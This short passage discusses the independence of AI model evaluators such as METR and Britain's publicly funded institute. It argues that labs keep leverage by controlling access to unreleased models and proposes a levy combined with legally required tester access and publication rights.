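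METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to use unreleased models. Britain's institute is publicly funded and needs the same permission. Because labs can refuse access, they have some influence even over testers they don't pay, so a levy would do more if the law also required labs to give testers access and let them publish. Donors could fund the testing instead, but the largest donor in AI safety also has money in Anthropic.
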